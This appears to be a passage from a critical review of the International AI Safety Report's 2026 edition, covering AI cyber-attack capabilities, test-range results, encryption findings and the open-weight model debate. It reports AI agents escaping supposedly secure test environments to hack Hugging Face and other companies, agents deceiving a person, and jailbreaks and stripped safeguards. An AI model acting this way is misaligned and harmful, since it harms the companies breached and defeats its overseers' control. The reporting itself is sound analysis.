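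In the body of the 2026 chapter, Bengio and colleagues attribute the figure to "one AI developer", without vouching for it or mentioning the doubts about it. In the key points at the head of the chapter, they drop the attribution and write that at least one real incident "has involved the use of semi-autonomous cyber capabilities". Black Hat MEA later used a heading that called semi-autonomous attacks "already operationally real". One company's account of its own investigation was by then being presented as settled fact. The account may well be accurate, and what AI agents did in the summer of 2026 makes it easier to believe, but those events cannot confirm a percentage from 2025.

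### What the 77% result measured

The report's most quoted cyber statistic is the 2026 edition's claim that one AI system found 77% of the planted flaws in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, held in August 2025. This is hard to reconcile with DARPA's final figures. According to TechInformed, the competing systems together found 54 planted flaws (86%) across 63 challenges and patched 43 (68%). No whole number out of 63 rounds to 77%, but early coverage of the final gave the number of challenges as 70, and 54 out of 70 is 77%. The 2026 edition's figure may therefore be the combined score of all the finalists, based on a count that DARPA later corrected, rather than the score of one system.

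The chapter's key points also say that the system that found 77% placed "in the top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams". The finalists in DARPA's contest were AI systems competing with one another, so this ranking probably belongs to a different competition. Neither slip changes the chapter's conclusion that AI had become good at finding flaws. But ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI safety report flags escalating threats*, written for lawyers and data managers, repeated the figure without its qualifications, reporting that AI systems "now discover 77% of software vulnerabilities in competitive settings". A reader who doesn't know that the flaws were planted could easily conclude that AI finds three quarters of the flaws in any program.

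Even a correct percentage would be weak evidence about attacks on real networks. The contest involved finding and repairing software flaws, and finding them is only one part of an attack. An intruder must also choose a target, get in, move through the network, stay unnoticed and steal or destroy something. Many intruders don't need a software flaw. In the security firm Mandiant's 2024 investigations, which TechInformed also cites, exploits were the most common way in but accounted for only a third of cases. Stolen passwords and other credentials accounted for 16%, and phishing for 14%.

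In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues largely agree with sceptics who say that competition scores exaggerate what AI can do on a real network. They warn that results from tests in which a model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to attacks in which it cannot. They also describe an AI system that came in the top 3% in picoCTF, a hacking competition for high-school students, but solved none of the challenges in PlaidCTF, which is for professionals.

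However, the sceptical argument about AI's ability to find software flaws has weakened since then. The edition already cited a critical flaw that Google's Big Sleep agent had found in a widely used database program. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities of this kind. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, states that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that nobody had planted.

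### Long attacks, from the test range to Hugging Face

Long attacks are hard for AI because errors accumulate. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete the whole attack only about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would succeed about 19% of the time, and at 98.4% about 60%. These figures are only a rough guide because real agents can retry a step, but they show how an agent can seem incapable of long attacks and then become quite good at them after a modest gain in reliability.

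Something like this happened in 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helps run the report's secretariat, recorded much of it. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI system can safely attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two of these ranges. One was built for a 32-step attack on a company's network and the other for a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

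The study found that performance rose "log-linearly" with the computing power a model used during the attempt, so each tenfold increase brought roughly the same gain, with no sign of a plateau. A test that stops early will therefore underestimate what an attacker with a larger budget could do. Bengio and colleagues had listed a similar problem among their evidence gaps. Outsiders had sometimes achieved better performance from a model than its developer had in testing, by building better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work.

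Later tests by AISI made the claim out of date. A new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete the industrial range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A single success is enough to show that a model can carry out the stages in sequence, but ten attempts are too few to rank the two models with any confidence. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%, and three in ten with a rate of about 7% to 65%.

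By December, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest range AISI had built, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that this range, Zero Energy, had no planted flaw for the models to find. This answers one of the objections to the DARPA contest. One of the two models got in on every run, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

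A cyber range is a simulation, so a failed attempt there has no consequences, whereas a clumsy attempt on a real company may set off an alarm and end the operation. Before July 2026, a sceptic could therefore have accepted all of AISI's early results and still doubted that AI agents would get far in a network where people were working.

That month OpenAI disclosed that its models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models and data. *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* (Underhill, 2026) reported that this happened during an internal security test. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure test environments and hacked into companies. Members of the US Congress demanded urgent action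 to find out what had happened, and the UN's scientific panel on AI discussed the breach in a brief that was itself criticised.

The breach made the 2026 edition's statement that AI systems "cannot yet execute" cyberattacks autonomously out of date, but it was not misuse. As far as anyone has reported, nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, so it is not direct evidence of how often criminals use AI or how much damage they do with it.

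It is also uncertain how easily a criminal could do the same. Developers often test unreleased models, and testers may remove safeguards to see the most a model can do. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had disabled some safeguards in an evaluation during which agents deceived a real person. A criminal who uses a public product has to get round its safeguards first. But any gap between unreleased and public models tends to close within months, and an attacker can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

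A less convincing argument for playing down these incidents is that they were a publicity stunt to show off the developers' tools. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected this, but it would have been an odd way to advertise, since the breach involved another company's systems and brought demands from Congress. Several competing developers also had similar incidents. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) counts Google and Meta as well as Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies whose models reached real systems that summer.

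Martin also reports that most of these models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. This doesn't necessarily mean the models were unskilled, since human attackers use the same methods because they work. The incidents provide little evidence about whether AI can break into a well-defended network, but many networks have weak defences.

### More attacks, or the same attacks with AI?

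The report's uncertainty about the overall number and severity of attacks has held up better. National cyber agencies share much of that uncertainty, though their warnings are far more urgent in tone than the report.

In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI could outpace current cybersecurity practice within months. They wrote in an advisory that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors and increases the speed and complexity of attacks" (quoted in The Straits Times, *AI cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report contains similar statements about speed and barriers but gives no such timetable. The following month, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) of the think tank Carnegie Europe went further in *When AI Agents Attack*, describing autonomous AI agents as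 "increasingly prevalent in cyberspace" and urging the European Union to monitor them in real time. Neither publication was written as a response to the report, so both are indirect criticism at most.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has commented most often, and its statements show how capability can grow faster than recorded harm. In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. He said the developers of Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a month. Yet Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that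 experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents in which attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security testers designed to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, names Artex as the framework attracting most attention and links it to an incident at the European Commission. The NCSC blamed the spread partly on "cheap, capable open models" and on illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

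The NCSC's announcement is the strongest challenge so far to the 2026 edition's uncertainty about the scale of attacks. It establishes that AI-assisted attacks have increased, but not whether the total number of attacks has. Suppose a country suffers 1,000 serious attacks a month, and the number that involve AI rises from 100 to 400. If the total stays at 1,000, attackers have only changed their tools. If it rises to 1,300, AI may have added 300 attacks, or defenders may have become better at detecting them.

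The NCSC stressed that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. This closely matches the 2026 edition's finding that AI had mainly sped up existing methods or increased their scale. The agency takes the same line in its annual review. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. A familiar attack can still do more harm if it comes before the victim has had time to install a patch.

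Some press coverage claimed more certainty than either the report or the agencies. ComplexDiscovery wrote that the report "quantifies" what professionals had sensed without hard data, and listed a 32% rise in identity-based attacks and a rise of nearly 93% in the volume of data that major ransomware groups stole. Both figures are in the 2026 edition, which took them from security companies. But they measure trends in crime, and the edition described AI as only a minor factor in the rise in data theft.

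Specialists disagree most openly with the report about whether attackers or defenders benefit more. The 2026 edition leaves this undecided because the same AI system can help an attacker exploit a flaw or help a defender repair it first. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers benefit more. Chismon's argument, as Martin summarises it, is that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can run an AI agent on someone else's network and accept any damage it causes, while a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its own network risks shutting down its wards.

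Bengio and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. They wrote that the lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI tools makes it hard for defenders to use them in critical sectors, and that attackers face no such constraint. But they did not draw Chismon's conclusion. The record number of patches supports their caution, because when a software maker finds a flaw first, attackers cannot use it against organisations that update promptly. The NCSC keeps telling organisations to update promptly because many do not.

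By this measure, the 2026 edition now looks somewhat mild about the near future, though not about the past. Horne warned of an unprecedented rise before the NCSC could show one, whereas the 2026 edition stated only what the evidence had established. An agency whose job is to get organisations to prepare has good reason to warn early, but a scientific review that did the same could be accused of alarmism if the rise never came.

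### Encryption

Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 edition that some tasks needed abilities that current AI systems lacked, "such as the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption". This brief remark has dated badly, and two developments in the second half of 2026 are relevant to it.

The September development concerned RSA, an encryption method whose security relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can recover the primes can read the messages. Larger numbers are harder to factor. Researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. It was broken twice in September 2026, both times with the help of AI coding agents, according to PostQuantum.com.

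The agents adapted existing open-source factoring software to run on graphics processors and ran it on idle machines, rather than doing the arithmetic themselves. The records are therefore almost no evidence against the remark about models' numerical reasoning, but they do show that it identified the wrong obstacle. A person who cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally can still write a program that does, and so can an AI agent. The practical effect on security is limited for now, because most websites use 2048-bit keys, which are vastly harder to factor.

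Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of December 2026 counters the remark more directly. The companies said that, while testing unreleased models, they had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet", as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption*. A few days earlier, the US government had said that AI companies' discoveries affected some cryptographic systems in current use. According to The Record, Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

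Finding such a weakness takes mathematical insight as well as computing power, so it is no longer safe to assume that cryptography is beyond AI. The significance of the discoveries is harder to judge, because the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. A "weakness" could be anything from a shortcut that slightly speeds up a still infeasible calculation to a method that an attacker could use next year. The discoverers, like those who broke the RSA records, were working openly or with their government's knowledge. No one has reported a criminal using AI to break strong encryption.

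### Can an annual report keep up?

A review that takes a year to write will always be behind in a field that changes as quickly as AI. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argued that the progress of frontier models changes the calculation of risk for every organisation. According to fromIT, a British IT security firm, one consequence is that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date. Haigh was addressing organisations that assess their own risks, so this is only indirect criticism of the report. But the report's 2026 edition relies on evidence from before December 2025, so its account of AI's cyber capabilities is likely to be out of date too.

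The report's leaders had acknowledged the difficulty before that edition appeared, and began the Key Updates to address it. In their October 2025 article in Transformer, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl also described the less obvious danger that people get used to each advance so quickly that they lose their sense of how fast things are changing. They wrote that abilities that would have been startling a year earlier had become "footnotes in product updates".

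Their cyber examples show what a faster publication could add. In one study, the best models' success rate at producing a working exploit for a known vulnerability in a single attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found seven confirmed zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, while its successor GPT-5 found 22. Anyone relying on the January 2025 edition would have missed both changes for a year. The article called their net effect on the balance between attackers and defenders unclear.

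The reply is only partly convincing, because no Key Update has yet covered the period that most needed one. Both Updates came out before the 2026 edition, so they could not cover the Mythos models, AISI's later tests, the Hugging Face breach or the encryption results, which all came between April and December 2026. The NCSC could publish its assessments within days or weeks of the events because a government agency can put out a blog post under an official's name. The report's writers first seek comments from the Expert Advisory Panel.

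Some findings need updating much sooner than others. Statements that AI cannot yet do something went out of date within months, first on long attacks and then on encryption. The finding that attackers use AI needed only stronger wording, and the finding that nobody can measure AI's effect on the total number of attacks needed no change. A Key Update limited to what AI systems can now do would be short and would replace the statements that go out of date fastest.

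## What do supporters of open-weight models object to?

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced a rise in AI-assisted attacks and partly blamed cheap, capable open models. Supporters of open-weight models usually respond to such charges by saying that critics should count only the harm a release adds to what search engines and closed models already make possible. They also argue that openness helps defenders and outside researchers, and that restricting it leaves too much power with a few companies.

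Supporters of open-weight models have aimed almost none of their objections at the International AI Safety Report, so the objections are indirect criticism of it. Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, do not appear to have published any response to the report. Meta, Mistral and people at the research group EleutherAI have taken public positions on openness, but in statements about other things. Hugging Face, Meta and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed the draft of the 2026 edition, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI reviewed it informally, but this doesn't show that they agreed with it. Some of the objections match what the report already says.

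### What the report says about open weights

The January 2025 edition placed its chapter on open weights among those on risk. It credited open-weight models with helping research and innovation, but warned that they also help malicious users and that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues added that makers of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, often adopt safety techniques that others worked out on open ones. They also reported that people had retrained many open models to do harmful things or ignore their safeguards, and called the methods for preventing this "immature".

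In section 3.4 of the 2026 edition, among the chapters on managing risk, Bengio and colleagues discuss open-weight models, starting with their benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most of the world can only build on what others release. A small team with the weights can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and run it without sending sensitive data to another company. More outsiders can also look for flaws, though they won't necessarily find them.

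The risks of open-weight models come from the same freedom to download and modify them. A malicious user can retrain the model, delete code that blocks harmful requests or undo the safety training, and the developer cannot notice. Attackers may also use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users but not anyone who has kept a copy.

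Section 3.4 repeats the Second Key Update's estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed models by less than a year, although the caption to its chart says "approximately one year". Later estimates are shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap at about four months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). "Less than a year" is still true, but a government that took it to mean ten or eleven months would have planned for too long a lag.

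The report makes no policy recommendations, but one sentence in this mostly descriptive chapter comes close. It says that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers of open-weight models "should not release models without ..." and should include tests that account for bad actors retraining the model.

### Compared with what?

To illustrate the argument about marginal risk, suppose 1,000 people a year attempt the same kind of cyberattack, and their success depends on the tools they can get.

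| What attackers can use | Successful attacks a year | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines only | 20 | |
| Search engines and closed models | 30 | 10 |
| All of these and a new open-weight model without its safeguards | 36 | 6 |

The marginal risk of releasing the open model is six attacks, because 30 of the 36 would have succeeded anyway. The difference of 16 between the first and last rows overstates this risk, since closed models would still be available if the new model were kept private. If defenders also used the open model and stopped eight of the 36 attacks, 28 would succeed, two fewer than without the release, and the release would have made people safer.

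Bengio and colleagues accept this way of counting as one approach to judging a release, but warn in Section 3.4 that it is hard to apply and that small increases can add up. If five more developers each release a slightly better model that adds three successful attacks, each developer can truthfully say that its own release added only three. Together with the first release, however, they have raised the total from 30 to 51.

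OpenAI considered marginal risk when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019, in August 2025. Before the release, it retrained gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the result was no more dangerous than models already available. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, object that this ties the decision to "a moving target", with no outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

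The baseline also depends on how well closed models refuse harmful requests. If anyone can talk a closed model into helping, an equally capable open one adds little risk. Supporters have some evidence that closed models' safeguards can be beaten. The Second Key Update reported that sophisticated attackers given ten tries got past safeguards about half the time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the testing group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google. Universal jailbreaks are tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

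The same article also describes contrary evidence from tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 therefore adds a good deal of risk compared with Claude, but perhaps not much compared with a jailbroken model from xAI. This also means that an open model's marginal risk rises when equally capable closed models get better at refusing, even though the open model has not changed.

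Nobody has real figures to fill in the table for biology. The Boston laboratory trial comes closest to providing them, because its researchers switched off the models' safety filters, much as an attacker would with an open model. Its results did not rule out a moderate effect.

### Openness as a defence

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gave supporters a concrete example. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model had refused to help. The best closed models generally refuse cybersecurity requests, partly because the answers could also help attackers.

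The open model was GLM-5.2, so the trait that alarmed SaferAI also made the model useful to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated. He says attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

The problem may be the refusal rather than the secrecy of the weights, since a developer could give vetted defenders a closed model that answers their questions. But a company under attack needs help within hours, and until developers can approve defenders that quickly, the supporters have a good point. Section 3.4 of the 2026 edition lists research, access and privacy among the benefits of open weights, but omits their use by defenders whom closed models refuse to help.

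The argument about outside researchers is older. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from 2023, calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". Its signatories include Biderman, Mark Surman of Mozilla, and Alondra Nelson, one of the report's Senior Advisers. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* describes how Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 experts in November 2024 to work on approaches to safety based on openness. After the Paris summit, Mozilla complained in *Paris AI Action Summit* that open source AI "was framed as a risk" at Bletchley Park, where governments agreed to set up the report. That complaint about the Bletchley summit is about as close as Mozilla has come to criticising the report.

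Supporters often compare open models with open-source software, in which outsiders find and repair flaws. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that the comparison fails because people can easily strip a model's safeguards and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. A developer could instead keep the weights private and let researchers study the model under supervision, but the developer would then choose who those researchers are.

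### Who controls the models

In July 2026 the French developer Mistral complained about a different assessment, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which had given it a failing grade. Mistral said the index penalised it for publishing its weights. In its statement, quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it described "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe" as a risk in itself. Elizabeth Seger, who helped to write the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, called preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The NTIA, a US government agency, has also credited open weights with taking market control away from a few large developers, while warning of misuse.

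This objection applies more strongly to the 2026 edition than to the January 2025 edition, which had a chapter on market concentration that noted that three companies controlled 67% of cloud computing services. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and no such chapter, and its section 3.4 does not mention concentrated power as a downside of keeping weights private. A policymaker who read only that section could weigh the risk of misuse against the benefits for research and access without considering concentrated power.

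However, publishing weights spreads the use of a model more than the ability to make one. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and Hedlin points out that most of the capable open models are Chinese. Developers can also stop publishing weights at any time. Meta championed open weights for years but launched Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model in July 2026. MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version.

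### Defences outside the model

*AI as Normal Technology* makes the most developed case against relying on control of the models themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in April 2025. Both writers had roles in the 2026 edition of the report. The essay discusses AI policy in general, so its criticism of the report is also indirect.

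Supporters of open-weight models start by arguing that a model seldom has enough context to recognise misuse. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask it to search public profiles, pick out certain employees and write each of them a persuasive email. A marketing department might ask for the same things. Only the attacker knows that the requests are part of an attack, so the model cannot reliably refuse them without also refusing honest users.

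Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, where an attacker has to act. They recommend email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training to counter phishing, and procurement controls and screening to counter biological weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" to mean attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, including bans on open weights, and they think such policies would backfire. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. If many products rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, and a society that relies on keeping weights secret will be unprepared if they leak. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, and they count open releases among the ways to achieve it, but they recommend pursuing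 this option cautiously and being ready to change course.

The 2026 edition agrees with part of this. Section 3.5 covers resilience, but it treats outside defences as an additional layer rather than the main one.

Biological misuse is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Each harmful email that gets past a filter does limited damage and helps engineers improve the filter, but a biological attack that got past the checks might kill a great many people before the checks could be improved. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting dangerous materials works just as well when the attacker uses AI. That may be true of each attempt, but AI could also increase the number of attempts. If there are 20 attempts a year and screening stops 95% of them, one gets through. If the number rises to 100, five get through, and screening would have to stop 99% to bring the figure back to one.

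Nobody knows whether screening works that well. Section 3.5 lists checks on DNA orders and customers, networks for detecting outbreaks early, and stockpiles of vaccines and medicines. But it reports little concrete evidence that resilience measures of any kind work against AI-related threats. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor can cite decades of experience with downstream defences.

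They also claim that safeguards built into a model are inherently brittle, which looks too sweeping for biology. Refusals are easy to remove, but it is harder to add knowledge that a model never learned. According to section 3.4, filtering harmful material out of the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added later, though it may also remove useful abilities. The Second Key Update suggested that filtering may work better against complex harms such as weapons development than against simple ones such as offensive text. Supporters of openness could welcome filtering, because a filtered model keeps much of its protection after release.

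Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they argue that governments should strengthen defences outside the model anyway. Better screening of DNA orders would also stop attackers who use a stolen model or no AI at all.

### The opposite complaint

Other critics think people take the danger of open models too lightly. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay, criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for writing nearly 20,000 words on AI risks without mentioning open models. It makes a similar complaint about *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. AI companies train models to refuse, monitor how people use them and ban dangerous users. The essay points out that all three defences fail once someone runs a model on their own computer.

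Kokotajlo had replied that by the time open models became dangerous, much stronger closed systems would probably find and stop any terrorists who used them. The essay answers that this would require worldwide surveillance, which no country could set up alone and few AI leaders would publicly defend. Its author values open models and does not support regulating them today, but wants people to look for alternatives while there is time.

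Only a milder version of this criticism applies to the report, since section 3.4 spells out most of these weaknesses. The 2026 edition's opening list of key developments includes the extra safeguards that companies put on models that might help novices make biological weapons. It does not mention open-weight models, although these were catching up and people can remove any safeguards on them.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, show that a closed model's safeguards may offer protection only briefly. By July 2025, an updated version of DeepSeek's open R1 model was outscoring Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stricter protection, on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure the same things as Anthropic's risk tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4. But DeepSeek had apparently published no biological tests that could show whether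 it was.

In September 2026, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. Both companies have a financial interest in the debate, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

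### Tests and tiers instead of a ban

The companies that disagree most about open weights still generally oppose banning them. In July 2026 Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and others signed an open letter urging the US government not to impose a ban, and OpenAI and Google signed later. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei said he would not support a ban either. According to Perrigo, he wanted the government to test every model above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. The 2026 edition of the report does not propose a ban, so signing the letter is not evidence of disagreement with the report.

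In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations proposes tiered release, with conditions that get stricter as the risk rises. Government AI safety institutes would lead in setting thresholds and designing tests for particular threats. Anyone could download a model that stayed below the thresholds. Only verified researchers could download a model that exceeded them, under rules like those that protect medical databases such as UK Biobank. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

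Petropoulos and colleagues cite the January 2025 edition's chapter on open weights in support of their proposal, which is one of the few direct responses to the report on this subject. Their shorter article says the report has warned that future open releases are likely to help "even moderately skilled actors" with cyberattacks or biological experiments. The 2026 edition is less definite, stating in Section 3.4 that open weights "can exacerbate" the risks of misuse.

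Tiered release also has weaknesses. A single leaked copy would turn a restricted model into an open one, and the rules would bind only developers who accepted them or whose governments enforced them.

MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, would rely on enforcement. He criticises the US government's voluntary safety reviews for apparently leaving out open models, and wants open and closed models to face the same tests. If an open model failed, the government would ban it and make hosting sites and cloud companies remove it. He concedes that some people would still obtain it, but compares this with gun control, which he says has improved public safety even though some criminals still have guns. The evidence in Section 3.4 partly supports him, since removal from hosting sites deters casual users but not determined ones. A ban could therefore do a lot to reduce fraud, which many casual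 offenders commit, but much less to prevent a biological attack, which would take only one determined group.

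## Why do groups concerned with present harms fault the report's focus?

Both sides of the dispute over open weights accept that the misuse of powerful models deserves governments' attention, but other critics doubt that it deserves so much. They think people who discuss AI safety dwell on what a terrorist or hacker might do with a better model, and neglect the discrimination, surveillance and abuse that AI already makes easier.

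Most of this criticism is indirect and targets AI companies, the safety debate in general or the United Nations. The main exception is Roel Dobbe's direct response to the report's first full edition. Dobbe is an engineer at Delft University of Technology who used to work at the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group.

### Dobbe's argument from system safety

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that deals with hazards in complicated systems such as aviation and power supply. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, treats safety as a property of the whole system. For an aircraft, that system includes the software, the pilots, their training, the airline's procedures and the regulator. Engineers cannot establish that the software is safe by examining it alone, because accidents can happen when parts that each work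 properly interact badly.

Leveson therefore separates safety from reliability, which is whether a component does what it should. Dobbe gives an example of each without the other. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A facial recognition system may be extremely accurate, but a malicious user can use that accuracy to single out the people they want to marginalise.

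Dobbe thinks the January 2025 edition confuses the two. Its glossary defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and a system as one or more models plus components such as interfaces and content filters. That definition leaves out the user and the organisation that deploys the model. Dobbe objects that the definition draws attention away from other remedies, such as training requirements, work procedures and bans.

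The facial recognition example is the most clearly relevant to misuse, since a model can work exactly as designed and still help a criminal. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues mention executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters. Suppose a fraudster clones a finance director's voice and tells an employee to make an urgent payment. The recording might contain nothing that a filter would flag as harmful. A system safety engineer would start from the hazard that the company can send money on the word of someone whose identity nobody has checked. The company could require employees to ring the director back on a known number, which would work equally well against a human mimic.

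Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in arguing for defences outside the model. Dobbe goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron". He argues that engineers can state safety goals only for a particular context. Without one, he says, developers keep patching problems by adding more software on top of a model they do not understand. He would prefer simpler models for much safety-critical work.

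This advice suits accidents better than misuse. A hospital that chooses a simpler model for its own wards has no control over the model a ransomware gang uses against it. The advice is even harder to apply to biological weapons. An airline can work through the hazards of flying with its suppliers and regulator, but the DNA suppliers, universities, AI companies and health agencies of dozens of countries have no common management.

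Dobbe agrees with much of the January 2025 edition, including its finding that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs, and its account of competitive pressure and of how much more companies know than governments. He also welcomes a passage on the need for system safety, but regrets that the executive summary omits it. The edition reports that technical safeguards have serious limits, which Dobbe says people who work mainly on the model should expect.

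By 2026 Dobbe's ideas had some representation. He reviewed the second edition informally, and Shalaleh Rismani, who has written with him on hazard analysis, was one of its core writers. That edition has a section on making society more resilient. But the countermeasures it lists against fraud and fake sexual images are still mostly technical, such as warning labels, detection tools, watermarks and filtered training data. In one study it cites, labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Bengio and colleagues also concede that sexual images of children do harm even when everyone knows they are synthetic. Better detection does little for those children, who need the images taken down and the people making them stopped.

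### What the 2026 edition left out

Dobbe also complained that the January 2025 edition listed its risks without explaining how the writers had chosen them. The 2026 edition explains its choice and covers fewer risks. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues name bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the subjects dropped from the earlier edition. Privacy and copyright had their own sections in 2025.

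| | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Fake content; manipulation of opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | The same four subjects, with fraud and other crime in the first |
| **Malfunctions** | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| **Systemic risks** | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

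The report went from 13 subjects to eight but kept all four on misuse. Biological weapons and cyberattacks therefore make up a larger part of what a reader sees, although the change does not strengthen the evidence about them.

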